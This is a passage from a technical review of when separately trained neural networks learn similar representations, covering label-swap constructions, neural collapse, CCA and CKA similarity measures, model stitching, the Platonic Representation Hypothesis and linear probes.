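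| r | Probability of the top label | KL divergence | Squared logit distance | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77.6% | 0.18 | 8 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 98.7% | 0.033 | 50 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 99.99% | 0.00045 | 200 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 99.9999996% | 0.00000004 | 800 | 0.5 |

The squared logit distance is the sum of the squared differences between the two models' logits for a photograph, averaged over photographs. Here the models differ by r on two logits, so the distance is 2r², which grows while the KL divergence approaches zero.

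Someone who sees only labels would struggle to tell the two models apart. If the original model generates the labels, the number of labelled photographs needed, on average, before the data favour the original over the swapped model by 20 to 1 is about 6,600 when r is 10 and about 73 million when r is 20.

Yet the embeddings differ substantially. In the original model, a straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. In the swapped model, cats and dogs lie at opposite ends of one axis and trucks and ships at opposite ends of the other, so no straight line separates the animals from the vehicles. A linear probe for "animal" could reach 100% accuracy on the original model, but at most 75% on the swapped one.

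### The order of the unlikely labels

KL divergence multiplies each label's log-ratio by the label's probability. When r is 10, the original model gives a cat photograph a probability of about one in 22,000 of being a dog and one in 485 million of being a truck. The swapped model reverses these two probabilities. Each label's log-ratio then has a magnitude of 10, but the larger probability is only 0.000045. As r increases, the log-ratios grow in proportion to r while the probabilities shrink exponentially, so the products approach zero.

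KL divergence weights each label by its probability, but the embedding is a linear function of m log-ratios that are not scaled down when their labels are improbable. For a photograph of a cat, whether the model considers "dog" or "truck" more likely determines whether cats lie next to dogs or opposite them. The order of the unlikely labels therefore determines much of the geometry, though it barely affects KL divergence.

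Other common measures have the same weakness. The two models always agree on the top label, so their accuracies are equal, and when r is 10 no probability differs by more than 0.000045. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) show that the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of KL, gives essentially no better guarantee. The logit distance doesn't have this weakness, because it gives a difference in an unlikely label's logit as much weight as one in a likely label's.

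In practice, models often give many labels almost no probability. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) point out that a classifier may be confident that an image shows a cat or a dog and give "spaceship" and "chair" almost no probability, and that often only a few tokens could plausibly come next in a text. Suppose ten tokens are plausible after some text and the embedding has 768 dimensions. Close agreement in KL divergence then fixes about nine log-ratios, which constrain the text's embedding in at most nine directions. Only the other tokens constrain the remaining directions, and their probabilities hardly affect the divergence.

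### Equal losses

The swapped model also fits the labels exactly as well as the original. If every photograph of a cat has the label "cat", and likewise for the other classes, both models have the loss

2 log(1 + e^−r),

which is 0.013 when r is 5 and 0.00009 when r is 10. Lengthening the unembeddings brings both losses as close to zero as we like, and the mean CCA stays at 0.5.

This is a case of a corollary that Nielsen and colleagues prove. If each distinct input in a data set has only one label, and there are at least m + 1 labels, two models can both have an arbitrarily small cross-entropy loss even though no linear map relates their embeddings. The corollary matters more than the theorem for comparing trained networks, because people usually train a network to fit data rather than to match another network.

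The condition that each photograph has a single label matters because a model can't bring its loss to zero if several people label each photograph and sometimes disagree. The best probabilities for ambiguous photographs are then no longer extreme. If one in ten people mistakes a certain cat for a dog, a model that gives "dog" a negligible probability for that photograph has a noticeably higher loss. Such disagreement determines the order of the labels that people confuse, but provides no information about labels that nobody chooses.

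### The general proof

The general theorem doesn't require a circle. It assumes that all unembeddings have the same length r, and that each embedding makes an acute angle with one label's unembedding and a larger angle with every other. For each input, the two models must agree on which label that is, on the length of the embedding, and on its angle to that label's unembedding. Under these conditions, the KL divergence goes to zero as r grows.

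1. Let c be the length of an embedding. Any other label's probability is smaller than the top label's by a factor of exp(−cr × gap), where the gap is the difference between the cosines of their angles to the embedding. The gap is positive, so the top label's probability approaches 1 in both models, and its log-ratio approaches zero.

2. For any other label, both logits lie between −cr and cr, so they differ by at most 2cr. The logarithms of the two normalisers also differ by at most 2cr. The log-ratio is therefore at most 4cr, but its weight is at most exp(−cr × gap), and the product goes to zero.

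Averaging over inputs completes the proof for any finite data set. With infinitely many inputs, the proof also requires that few of them lie near a boundary between two labels, where the gap is nearly zero.

Neither step depends on how the labels are arranged relative to one another, so we can permute them freely. Nielsen and colleagues show that no linear map can undo the permutation by looking at embeddings near the boundary between two labels. In two dimensions, their labels sit at the same four angles as in the example, and they swap the ones at 180° and 270°. The boundary between the labels at 90° and 180° is at 135°. Embeddings just below 135° stay where they are, while those just above it rotate by 90° along with their label. Embeddings that are arbitrarily close together in one model are therefore about 90° apart in the other. No linear map can do this, because linear maps are continuous.

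The same argument excludes every continuous map, which seems almost too strong, since neural networks compute continuous functions. Nielsen and colleagues note that if each model gives every input its own embedding, at least one of the two embedding functions must be discontinuous. Both functions can be smooth if several inputs may share an embedding, as in the example with four labels, where all photographs of cats have the same embedding.

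### The simulation

To measure the effect, Nielsen and colleagues built pairs of models in two dimensions. They spaced the unembeddings evenly around a circle and sampled embeddings that were closer in angle to their own label's unembedding than to any other. For the second model in each pair, they permuted the labels together with their clusters of embeddings. They then lengthened the unembeddings in both models without changing their directions.

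| Length of unembeddings | KL divergence | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8866 | 0.0006 |
| 6 | 0.2230 | 0.0007 |
| 9 | 0.0369 | 0.0004 |
| 12 | 0.0055 | 0.0006 |
| 15 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 |
| 18 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

The KL divergence falls by almost four orders of magnitude, and the embeddings remain as unrelated as they were at the start.

The mean CCA is close to 0 here instead of 0.5 because a permutation of more labels can remove every linear relation. Five labels are enough if they are at the corners of a regular pentagon in the first model and are rearranged in the second so that neighbours end up two corners apart, as in a five-pointed star. Both canonical correlations are then exactly 0. The KL divergence is 0.022 when r is 10 and 0.00004 when r is 20.

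### How far does the construction reach?

Swapping two labels works when k is at least m + 2. For k = m + 1, Nielsen and colleagues instead move one label to an empty position. In two dimensions, the labels at 0° and 90° stay where they are, while the one at 180° moves to 270° and its inputs move with it.

This version depends on the embeddings being spread out within each class. If each of the three classes were a single point, a linear map plus a shift could take the three points to their new positions, just as it can take any triangle to any other. Shifts don't affect mean CCA, so it would be 1. The same holds for m + 1 points in m dimensions, as long as they don't all lie in a lower-dimensional plane. So with k = m + 1 and tightly clustered classes, mean CCA stays close to 1 wherever the labels move.

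In high dimensions, a single swap also has little effect on measured similarity. Suppose 100 equally common labels sit at the two ends of 50 perpendicular axes, and each embedding points at its label. Swapping two labels on different axes leaves 49 of the 50 canonical correlations at 1 and lowers the other to 0, so the mean CCA is 0.98. There is still no linear map between the embeddings, but few researchers would call them dissimilar. Nielsen and colleagues observe that permuting more labels moves the embeddings further from a linear relation. For large networks, the practical question is therefore how much of the arrangement differs between training runs.

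### Neural collapse

Swapping labels changes nothing important in one arrangement of embeddings and unembeddings. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* that classifiers tend towards this arrangement when training continues after they classify every training example correctly, a process they call neural collapse. The embeddings of each class shrink towards their average, the class mean. The class means move as far apart as possible and approximately form a regular simplex, and the unembeddings line up with them, as summarised in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026).

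A regular simplex generalises the equilateral triangle to higher dimensions. Measured from their common centre, the class means all have the same length, and for k classes the angle between any two means has cosine −1/(k − 1). Three class means are 120° apart, and four are about 109.5° apart, at the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

On a simplex, all the other labels are equally far from "cat". If dog and truck trade places, all the angles stay the same, so a reflection turns one model into the other. The predictions don't change either. For a photograph at the centre of the cat class, the model gives dog, truck and ship equal probability, so the unlikely labels have no order to rearrange.

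But a simplex with k corners needs k − 1 dimensions, so it fits in m dimensions only if k is at most m + 1. The swapping construction starts at m + 2 labels, the smallest number for which the simplex doesn't fit. A classifier with 10 classes and 512 dimensions can easily fit a simplex. A language model with 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions can't place its tokens at equal angles, so some must be closer together than others, and their arrangement can differ between models.

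Collapse appears to make networks more alike when it occurs. In Wang and Palmer's pairs of networks, the cosines between class means approached the simplex values, and linear similarity increased markedly only after collapse had begun. Networks trained on ImageNet32, which contains very small images in 1,000 classes, didn't collapse, even though their 2,048-dimensional embeddings had enough dimensions for a simplex.

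Collapse on the training data also may not carry over to new data. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran, 2022) reports that it did not carry over for a standard network on CIFAR-10, and that in several settings more collapse in training accompanied worse performance on test data. Wang and Palmer's two networks for 100 classes were 75.7% and 76.0% accurate on test images, but both were right on only 69.2% of the images, and only one was right on about 13%.

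Collapse can also make a high mean CCA misleading. Suppose differences between class means account for 99% of the variance in every direction of the simplex, and the remaining 1% is unrelated between two networks. The canonical correlations in those directions would still be 0.99. Yet the unrelated 1% would contain everything that distinguishes one cat from another, such as pose or background.

### Does training find such pairs?

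Nielsen and colleagues note that the existence of these models doesn't imply that training will produce them, but the example suggests why it might. The original and swapped models have the same loss for every r, so the labels don't make either arrangement more likely. If one is more likely, the cause must be the network and the images. For instance, it may be easier for a network to learn nearby embeddings for similar-looking images, which would tend to put cats next to dogs but leave the position of ships fairly open.

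Once a network has learned one arrangement, it may also be hard for training to move it to another. For dog and truck to trade places on a circle, their unembeddings have to pass each other. If the unembeddings have equal lengths, they coincide as they pass. The model then can't distinguish dogs from trucks, so its average loss on those photographs is at least 0.69. Gradient descent rarely crosses such a barrier. In higher dimensions the two vectors can go around each other, so this argument is strongest for embeddings with very few dimensions.

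Training the network on another model's full probabilities instead of labels should help in principle, because the probabilities contain the order of the unlikely labels. But the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to a logit is the difference between the two models' probabilities for that label. For the swapped model with r = 10, this gradient is never larger than about 0.000045.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of training, called distillation, with two-dimensional embeddings and seven labels. They trained "student" networks to minimise the KL divergence from a trained "teacher" network. Teachers and students were about 99.9% accurate, but the mean CCA between them averaged only 0.58. Students trained to match the teacher's logits instead reached a mean CCA of 0.999 and a lower KL divergence. The students trained on KL divergence had therefore not fully minimised it,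 so their low CCA was partly due to incomplete optimisation.

Separately trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-dimensional embeddings also arranged some of their classes in different orders, but the KL divergence between their predictions was far from negligible. I know of no comparable demonstration that ordinary training of large networks produces both a tiny KL divergence and very different embeddings.

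### Theorems that assume a perfect optimum

Several identifiability results, including Reizinger and colleagues' theorem about classifiers, apply only to networks that reach the lowest possible loss. Nielsen and colleagues (2025) argue that such results may not be enough to guarantee similar representations in practice.

Suppose the original model with four labels and r = 10 generates the labels, and its embeddings are the true hidden factors. A network at the optimum recovers these factors up to a linear map. A network that learns the swapped arrangement has an expected loss only 0.00045 higher, but a linear regression on its embeddings explains just half of the variance in the factors. Requiring a smaller gap in the loss doesn't help unless we also limit r, because increasing r can make the gap arbitrarily small.

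The theorems about optimal networks remain true, but moving closer to the optimum need not bring the embeddings closer to the factors. The problem is worse when every input has a single certain label, because then no optimum exists and models can be near-optimal at best.

Nielsen and colleagues (2026) prove that a sufficiently small KL divergence does guarantee similar embeddings if we also assume that every label's probability is at least some fixed minimum, but the required divergence is too small to be useful in practice. The problem also depends on the objective. For LeJEPA, Klindt and colleagues give a bound that covers networks that only come close to the optimum.

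So the theorem alone can't explain why trained classifiers recover known factors in experiments such as those of Reizinger and colleagues. None of those networks was exactly at the optimum, and a low loss is also compatible with a scrambled arrangement. Something in the architecture, the data or the training process must have favoured the right arrangement.

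## How similar are networks that were trained separately to the same performance?

Identifiability theorems describe which embeddings fit a given set of predictions, but not which of these training will produce. To find out, researchers train the same network several times from different random starting weights, or collect networks that other groups have trained, and measure how similar the embeddings are. The results range from almost perfect linear agreement to scores barely above chance, partly because the networks really differ and partly because of how researchers measure similarity.

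### The same loss, with the classes in a different order

Nielsen and colleagues (2025) trained ten CIFAR-10 classifiers with different random seeds, and these show the clearest disagreement. Each was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image network, but with an embedding of only two dimensions. Photographs of the same class form a cluster, and a plot of the embeddings shows which clusters are neighbours.

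For the pair with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, the mean CCA between the embeddings was only 0.55. The truck cluster lay between the automobiles and the ships in the first run, but between the automobiles and the horses in the second.

A mean CCA of 0.55 is close to what chance alone would produce. Suppose each class were a single point, and the second network assigned the ten classes to its ten positions at random. The average squared canonical correlation would then be 2/9, because the embeddings have two dimensions and ten points can vary in nine independent ways around their average. The mean CCA would therefore average at most 0.47, the square root of 2/9.

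Still, the order of the classes around the circle isn't random. Automobiles were next to trucks in all ten runs, and cats were next to dogs in all ten. If the order were random, two given classes would be neighbours with probability 2/9, and the chance of their being neighbours in all ten runs would be about three in ten million. Airplanes and birds were neighbours in only five runs, and in four others the frogs came between them. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that some classes look so alike that separating them would hurt performance, while others fit equally well in several places.

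The two runs show that networks with equal losses can have different embeddings. They don't illustrate the theorem about KL divergence, which is a stronger claim, because their predictions weren't close. The KL divergence was about 1.1, so one network's probability for a label was typically about three times the other's.

Restricting representations to two dimensions is also unusual. Ten classes can be arranged around a circle in 181,440 different orders, counting rotations and reflections as the same, and each class has only two neighbours. An ordinary ResNet-18 has 512-dimensional representations, enough for the simplex of neural collapse, where all classes are equally far apart and so have no order that could differ between networks. Two such networks can still differ in the directions that don't affect their predictions.

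### Agreement that grows with training, data and width

Roeder and colleagues found much closer agreement in a simulation that also used two-dimensional embeddings. The inputs were points in a plane, with 20 extra coordinates of noise, and the angle of each point determined which of 18 classes it belonged to. To make sure the networks could express the true distribution, they first fitted one network to these classes, then used its predictions as labels for two new networks with the same architecture. The mean CCA between the new networks reached its maximum after about 4,000 training steps, and their embeddings were almost linearly related.

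Both experiments have two dimensions and more than enough labels, but only one produced near-linear agreement. A plausible reason is that the simulated classes already have an order. A point near the edge of one slice could almost belong to the next, so a network that places those two classes far apart will do badly on points near their shared edge. Each pair of neighbouring slices adds such a constraint, and together these constraints fix the order of the classes around the circle. Photographs provide this kind of constraint for similar classes, such as cats and dogs, but hardly any for dissimilar ones, such as frogs and airplanes.

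Roeder and colleagues then trained contrastive networks on CIFAR-10. Each network received a patch from the top half of a photograph and had to pick the matching patch from the bottom half from among patches from other photographs. The embeddings had 64 dimensions. The mean CCA between two networks rose during training, and was higher when the networks trained on more photographs and when their hidden layers were wider (the researchers tried 64 to 8,192 units).

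We would expect all three trends if more training, data and capacity bring networks closer to the optimum and the linear identifiability theorem approximately holds near it. But Roeder and colleagues didn't measure how close the networks' predictions were, so we can't tell whether the embeddings became similar because the predictions did. They also computed the correlations on training data, and networks may agree less on new photographs.

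A later experiment by Nielsen and colleagues (2025) includes the missing measurement. They again used points in a plane, with 4, 6, 10 or 18 classes, each made up of two opposite slices of a circle. For each number of classes, they trained networks with hidden layers of 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 units, with twenty random seeds per width, and kept those with an accuracy above 90%. To compare predictions, they used a distance between log-probabilities that, unlike KL divergence, bounds how different the embeddings can be. To compare embeddings, they used a measure that is 0 when two networks' embeddings are the same up to a restricted class of linear maps, and 1 when they are linearly unrelated.

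As the networks became wider, their embeddings and their predictions both became more similar, and the distance between predictions varied less from pair to pair. The embeddings may be more similar only because the predictions are. The experiment doesn't show that widening two networks would make their embeddings more similar if their predictions stayed equally far apart.

The accuracy threshold complicates this further, because it mostly removed narrow networks. With six classes, 16 of the 20 narrowest networks and all 20 of the widest passed. With 18 classes, only ten networks passed at a width of 64, and fewer than five passed at each of the two smallest widths, so Nielsen and colleagues left those two widths out. Narrow networks that only just passed may still have been less accurate than the wide ones, so differences in accuracy could explain part of the trend.

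The largest networks that Roeder and colleagues compared were four published versions of the language model GPT-2. They ran about 2,000 sentences through each version and took the vectors from the last layer and three earlier ones. They then computed SVCCA, a variant of CCA that first keeps only the directions with the most variance, in this case 16, 64, 256 or 768 of them. The last layer was much more similar across versions than the earlier layers, which fits the theory.

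But this is a loose test. The four versions have embeddings of different sizes, so if each satisfies the diversity condition, their effective complexities differ, and by Marconato and colleagues' theorem their predictions can't be identical. An invertible linear map can also change the SVCCA score, because SVCCA's first step keeps only the directions with the most variance, and the map may stretch a direction that would otherwise be dropped. A low score when few directions are kept would therefore be poor evidence against linear identifiability.

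### Joining one network to another

A similarity score doesn't show whether a difference between two representations matters for the rest of the network. Model stitching tests this more directly. It connects the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B through a simple layer, such as a linear one, and trains only that layer. If the joined network is nearly as accurate as the originals, B's last layers can use A's representation.

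Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used this method in 2021, in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*. They held that a similarity measure should ignore changes that don't affect a representation's quality, but acknowledged that it isn't always clear which changes those are. Stitching offers a practical test by ignoring any change that a simple layer can undo.

In the example with four labels on a circle, the original model and the one in which dog and truck trade places are both 100% accurate, but stitching distinguishes them. Suppose we feed the swapped model's embeddings through a linear layer into the original model's output layer. The swapped model puts cats and dogs at opposite ends of an axis, so a linear layer also sends them to opposite points. But the original output layer requires them to be about 90° apart, so it can classify at most one of the two correctly.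 The same holds for trucks and ships. The joined model is therefore at most 50% accurate, or 75% if the layer can also add a constant.

In other cases stitching is a looser test of similarity than CCA. Stitching works perfectly for the two ten-class classifiers with identical predictions and a mean CCA of about 0.02, because the linear layer can discard the 503 dimensions that don't affect the predictions.

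For ordinary classifiers, stitching at the last layer is too easy a test of similarity. If the differences between B's unembeddings are linearly independent, as they can be with ten classes and 512 dimensions, a linear stitching layer can produce any linear scores at B's output. Training it is then equivalent to training a new linear classifier on A's embeddings. Success shows only that the classes are linearly readable from A, not that A and B organise photographs in the same way. Stitching is more informative at earlier layers, where several of B's nonlinear layers still process the result.

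Stitching and similarity scores are related kinds of evidence, though. In *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment*, Insulla, Huang and Rosasco (2025) relate the properties of stitching to kernel alignment, the family of measures that includes CKA. They describe this as a first step towards such a theory.

### Do large networks converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis covers much more than separate runs of the same network. Huh and colleagues reported that models become more similar as they improve, even when they differ in architecture, training data and objective. They suggested that models approach a shared statistical model of reality. Their evidence includes comparisons of vision models with language models. The vision model is given a set of photographs and the language model is given their captions. One can then check, for instance, whether photographs that are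 close together in the vision model's representation have captions that are close together in the language model's.

The linear identifiability theorem doesn't apply to a vision model and a language model, because they have no labels in common and so can't make the same predictions. If they converge, something else must be the cause, perhaps that photographs and captions describe the same world.

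Testing the hypothesis is difficult because even unrelated representations get positive similarity scores. If we shuffle one network's inputs so that its embeddings no longer correspond to the other's, the average squared canonical correlation is m/(n − 1), where m is the number of dimensions in each network and n is the number of inputs. For unrelated embeddings with equal variance in every direction, the linear CKA is about m/(n + m). The table gives these chance levels for 1,000 inputs.

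| Dimensions | Canonical correlation (root mean square) | Linear CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 500 | 0.71 | 0.33 | 0.01 |

Larger models' representations usually have more dimensions, so their CCA and CKA scores can rise with size even if the models have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues call this the width confounder. It doesn't affect the width experiments of Roeder and of Nielsen, because they widened only the hidden layers and compared embeddings with a fixed number of dimensions.

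Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often don't know which layers of two networks to compare, so they compute a score for every pair of layers and report the highest. Two networks with 12 layers each have 144 pairs, and two with 48 layers each have 2,304. The highest of 2,304 chance scores will tend to exceed the highest of 144. Gröger and colleagues say that reporting the highest score is widespread. They cite as one example a 2025 study by Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla of how convergence changes across layers, during training and on unfamiliar data.

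To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs many times and repeat the entire search over layers after each shuffle. They choose a threshold c that few of the shuffled scores exceed. A real score T above the threshold becomes (T − c)/(1 − c), and a score below it becomes zero. With c = 0.30, for example, a real score of 0.40 becomes 0.14.

Nearest-neighbour overlap remained after this correction, while most of the trend in CKA disappeared. However, the exact distances did not converge, even among close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also observes that the link between performance and similarity in Huh and colleagues' work is limited to nearest-neighbour overlap.

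You, Jang and colleagues (2026) object in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They built a measure meant to be global but ignore exact distances. For each network, it connects all n inputs by the n − 1 links with the smallest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then calculates the share of links that two networks have in common. This share generally rose with model capacity, even after Gröger and colleagues' correction.

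You et al. conclude that convergence extends to global structure. I think their measure, the overlap between minimum spanning trees, is less global than they suggest. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree, so much of the overlap could come from local agreement.

They also compared distances by giving a shared link less weight the more its length differed between the two networks. As they made this penalty stricter, similarity fell and the trend with capacity flattened. But the penalty rose sharply after the most tolerant setting. In that setting, a link that is 10% longer in one network keeps 91% of its weight. In the next, it keeps 0.007%, and a link that is only 1% longer keeps 37%. Separately trained networks could therefore have roughly similar distances and still get a low similarity score in the stricter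 settings.

Even identical predictions don't determine the distances or neighbours in a softmax model's embeddings, so the networks' neighbours match more closely than the linear identifiability theorem would lead us to expect.

That agreement is also weaker at finer scales. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) compares the vision model DINOv2 with two language models on two collections of images with text. Their representations are much more similar in how clusters of inputs are arranged than in how inputs are arranged within a cluster. For most measures, the ten directions with the most variance account for most of the agreement. The exception is nearest-neighbour overlap, which needs about 100 directions.

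Nearest neighbours in large collections show the same limit. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) gives examples in which a vision model and a language model choose the same neighbour in a small collection but different ones in a larger collection, where each finds a better match. If a collection has only two photographs of sailing boats, both models will probably pair them. In a collection with hundreds, the nearest neighbour depends on details such as the weather, which a caption may not mention. So a high score on a small, varied collection shows that two models agree on broad categories, but not necessarily on finer details.

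### Why the findings conflict

The choice of measure can reverse a conclusion. Suppose two 500-dimensional networks share ten directions exactly and are unrelated in the other 490. The shared directions account for 80% of the variance, in equal parts. With plenty of inputs, the mean CCA is 0.02, because ten correlations are 1 and the rest are 0. The linear CKA is above 0.99, because it gives far more weight to directions with a large variance. Both scores are valid, since the high CKA reflects the networks' agreement about the main differences between inputs and the low CCA reflects their disagreement about everything else.

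The last layer may depend most on the training objective, which would reconcile different findings about which layers are most alike. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment*, a survey, describes work from 2021 in which supervised and self-supervised image networks had very similar intermediate layers but different final ones. In separately trained versions of GPT-2, the last layer was the most similar. All versions of GPT-2 learn to predict the next token, so their predictions constrain their last layers in the same way, while a classifier and a self-supervised network predict different things.

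Architecture may matter more in the early layers. The survey describes another comparison from 2021, between convolutional networks and vision transformers (which process an image as a sequence of patches). Their early layers differed and their later layers were similar, as measured by CKA. How similar two networks are may therefore depend on which layers are compared, even when the measure is the same.

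Similarity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Most studies use a single data set, and two networks that look similar on it may not look similar on another. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) tested this for a range of models and found that the training objective was a crucial factor in how consistent the similarities were. It also found that how closely similarity of representations corresponded to similarity of behaviour depended on the data set, and that the correspondence was strongest for data sets from a single domain. A close link between predictions and representations on one collection of images therefore may not hold on others.

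### What could make separately trained networks agree?

When networks agree more than their predictions require, something else must have led them to the same solution. Of the candidates, width has the longest record of evidence. The survey cites a 2019 paper on CKA by Kornblith and colleagues, which found systematic evidence that wider models learn more similar representations. Chance similarity might explain part of that trend if the wider models' representations also had more dimensions. The later experiments with fixed embedding dimensions are better evidence, but they can't separate the direct effect of width from its effect on predictions.

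Shared training data may also make models similar, since many large models learn from overlapping collections of internet text and images. *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) examined how similarity is affected by overlap between two models' training data and overlap between their tasks. Both kinds of overlap were associated with higher similarity, and the effect was strongest when they occurred together. Large models may therefore be similar because they learned from much the same data, rather than because every capable model must end up with the same representation.

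Training networks on more tasks can make their representations more similar, even if the networks have no task in common. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) compares networks that were each trained on one, two or three tasks, using only pairs with no shared task. CKA was substantially higher for networks trained on two tasks than for those trained on one. In layers 4 to 6, it levelled off at about 0.85 for two and three tasks. Networks trained on several tasks also varied less between random seeds. The single-task networks were highly accurate too, so failed training doesn't explain their lower similarity.

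The theorem about multi-task learning only partly explains this result. It shows why several tasks leave less freedom than one, but it compares networks that make the same predictions on the same tasks, and these networks had no predictions in common. Perhaps each set of tasks required the network to represent the same underlying facts about the inputs, and more tasks left fewer ways to represent them. The paper treats the result as partial evidence for one proposed explanation of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, that models converge because they have to solve more and more tasks.

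Kornblith and colleagues argued that networks may also become alike early in training, before they have learned much about the labels, if gradient descent starts with the same directions in each of them. The survey describes an early study that fits this account, which used SVCCA and found that lower layers soon settled into shared subspaces while higher layers continued to change. But these are observations of ordinary training. Showing that the early phase causes the later agreement would require changing only the first steps and seeing whether the final networks differ more.

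The evidence for regularisation, which includes penalties on large weights, is mostly theoretical. Suppose training adds a penalty equal to the average squared length of the embeddings plus the total squared length of the unembeddings. In one dimension, if these quantities are 4 and 1, the penalty is 5. If we divide every embedding by 1.41 and multiply every unembedding by the same number, the predictions don't change, but both quantities become 2 and the penalty falls to 4. Any other rescaling gives a higher penalty.

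The same argument works in m dimensions. Among the linear maps that leave the predictions unchanged, the penalty is lowest for one particular amount of stretching in each direction, so the embeddings can still differ only by rotations and reflections. If two networks satisfy the diversity condition, make identical predictions and minimise the penalised loss, they must agree on all distances and angles between embeddings. This might help explain a 2023 finding, also in the survey, that the coordinates of embeddings vary between training runs while the angles between them stay much the same. Developers usually penalise the network's weights rather than the lengths of its embeddings, so the argument applies only approximately.

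Other penalties can also remove the rotations. If two networks trained with Lachapelle and colleagues' sparsity penalty both recover the true factors, their representations match except for the order and scale of the coordinates.

However, a penalty on length can't determine which classes lie next to each other. In the four-label example, the original and swapped models have embeddings and unembeddings of the same lengths, so the penalty is the same for both orders.

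## What does this mean for trusting learned representations?

Under the diversity condition, softmax models with identical predictions have embeddings that differ only by an invertible linear map. A finding about one model's embeddings therefore holds for every model with the same predictions only if no such map can change it. Only some uses of representations rely solely on findings of this kind.

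The theorem is about the embeddings of models that make identical predictions. In practice, separately trained models make different predictions, and most probes read hidden representations instead of those embeddings. The theory can still show which conclusions are unsafe in these cases, but only measurements can support the other conclusions.

### Properties that all equivalent models share or lack

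Language models have many linear regularities. For example, the difference between the unembeddings of "easiest" and "easy" tends to be parallel to the difference between the unembeddings of "luckiest" and "lucky". Marconato and colleagues asked whether such a regularity could be peculiar to one model, and proved that, under suitable conditions, several linear properties hold in either all or none of the models that share a next-token distribution.

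To see why parallel differences are such a property, suppose that g(easiest) − g(easy) equals β times g(luckiest) − g(lucky), for some non-zero number β. The inner product of f(x) with a difference between two unembeddings is the log-ratio of the two tokens' probabilities, so for every text x,

log [p(easiest | x) / p(easy | x)] = β log [p(luckiest | x) / p(lucky | x)].

This equation contains only probabilities, so it also holds for any other model with the same predictions. In that model, the first difference minus β times the second is orthogonal to every embedding. If the embeddings span all m dimensions, this vector must be zero, so the two differences are parallel there too.

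Suppose the differences are (1, 1) and (2, 2), so β is 0.5, and a text has the embedding (1, 0.5). The log-ratios are 1.5 and 3, so "easiest" is 4.5 times as probable as "easy" and "luckiest" is 20 times as probable as "lucky". A second model halves the first coordinate of every embedding and doubles the first coordinate of every unembedding. Its differences are (2, 1) and (4, 2), which are still parallel, and the log-ratios are still 1.5 and 3.

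Other angles do change. If the difference between "cats" and "cat" is (1, −1) in the first model, it is perpendicular to the difference between "easiest" and "easy". In the second model it is (2, −1), and the cosine of the angle between the two differences is 0.6. Both models make the same predictions, but only the first has the right angle that someone might take as a sign that the model treats plurals and superlatives independently.

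If the diversity condition fails, the differences only need to be parallel in the part of the space that affects the predictions. For example, if every embedding has a third coordinate of zero, a model with the differences (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 5) makes the same predictions as one with (1, 1, 0) and (2, 2, 0).

The other properties in the theorem are about questions. Take a text x and append a question q, such as "Is the text written in English?" The model represents the question linearly if one matrix B and one vector c give f(xq) = B f(x) + c for every text, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. If a second model's embeddings satisfy f = A f′, substituting gives

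f′(xq) = A⁻¹BA f′(x) + A⁻¹c,

which has the same form. So if either model represents the question linearly, the other does too. It also follows that a linear probe on the embedding of the text alone can reproduce the model's probabilities of answering "yes" or "no". Without the diversity condition, the theorem requires the relevant directions to be among those that affect the predictions.

### What a linear probe can show

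Most probes predict labels that people have assigned, rather than the model's own answer to a question. If two models have identical predictions and satisfy the diversity condition, any such probe on one model's embeddings has an exact counterpart on the other's. Equal accuracy or a small KL divergence does not guarantee this, as the "animal" probe on the two four-label models showed. Nielsen and colleagues (2026) also found that networks trained to match a teacher's probabilities can lose concepts that a linear probe could read from the teacher.

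A successful probe shows that a representation contains information, but not that the model uses it. Sevetlidis (2026) points out in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* that one can append any information to a representation and have the output layer ignore it. The information is then easy to probe, even though the model's predictions stay the same.

We can calculate which directions in the embedding affect the model's predictions. Moving f(x) by a vector v changes the log-ratio of label y to the reference label by v·g̃(y). In a classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings and 10 classes, a probe might identify the camera that took each photograph using only directions that don't affect the predictions. When the diversity condition holds, every direction affects some log-ratio, though perhaps only between two labels to which the model assigns very low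 probability.

Hidden representations pass through further nonlinear layers, so there is no equally simple formula for their effect on the output. Researchers instead remove or replace part of the representation and check whether the output changes. Tang and colleagues did this by copying part of Llama-3-8B's hidden representation from one prompt to another. A probe alone could not have shown that the model used that part.

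Even when the information is present, it may not be what the probe's name suggests. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes to recognise harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. Both kinds contain alarming words, as in "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" He compared the probes with classifiers that used only the prompt's words or characters. He scored them by AUC, the probability that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

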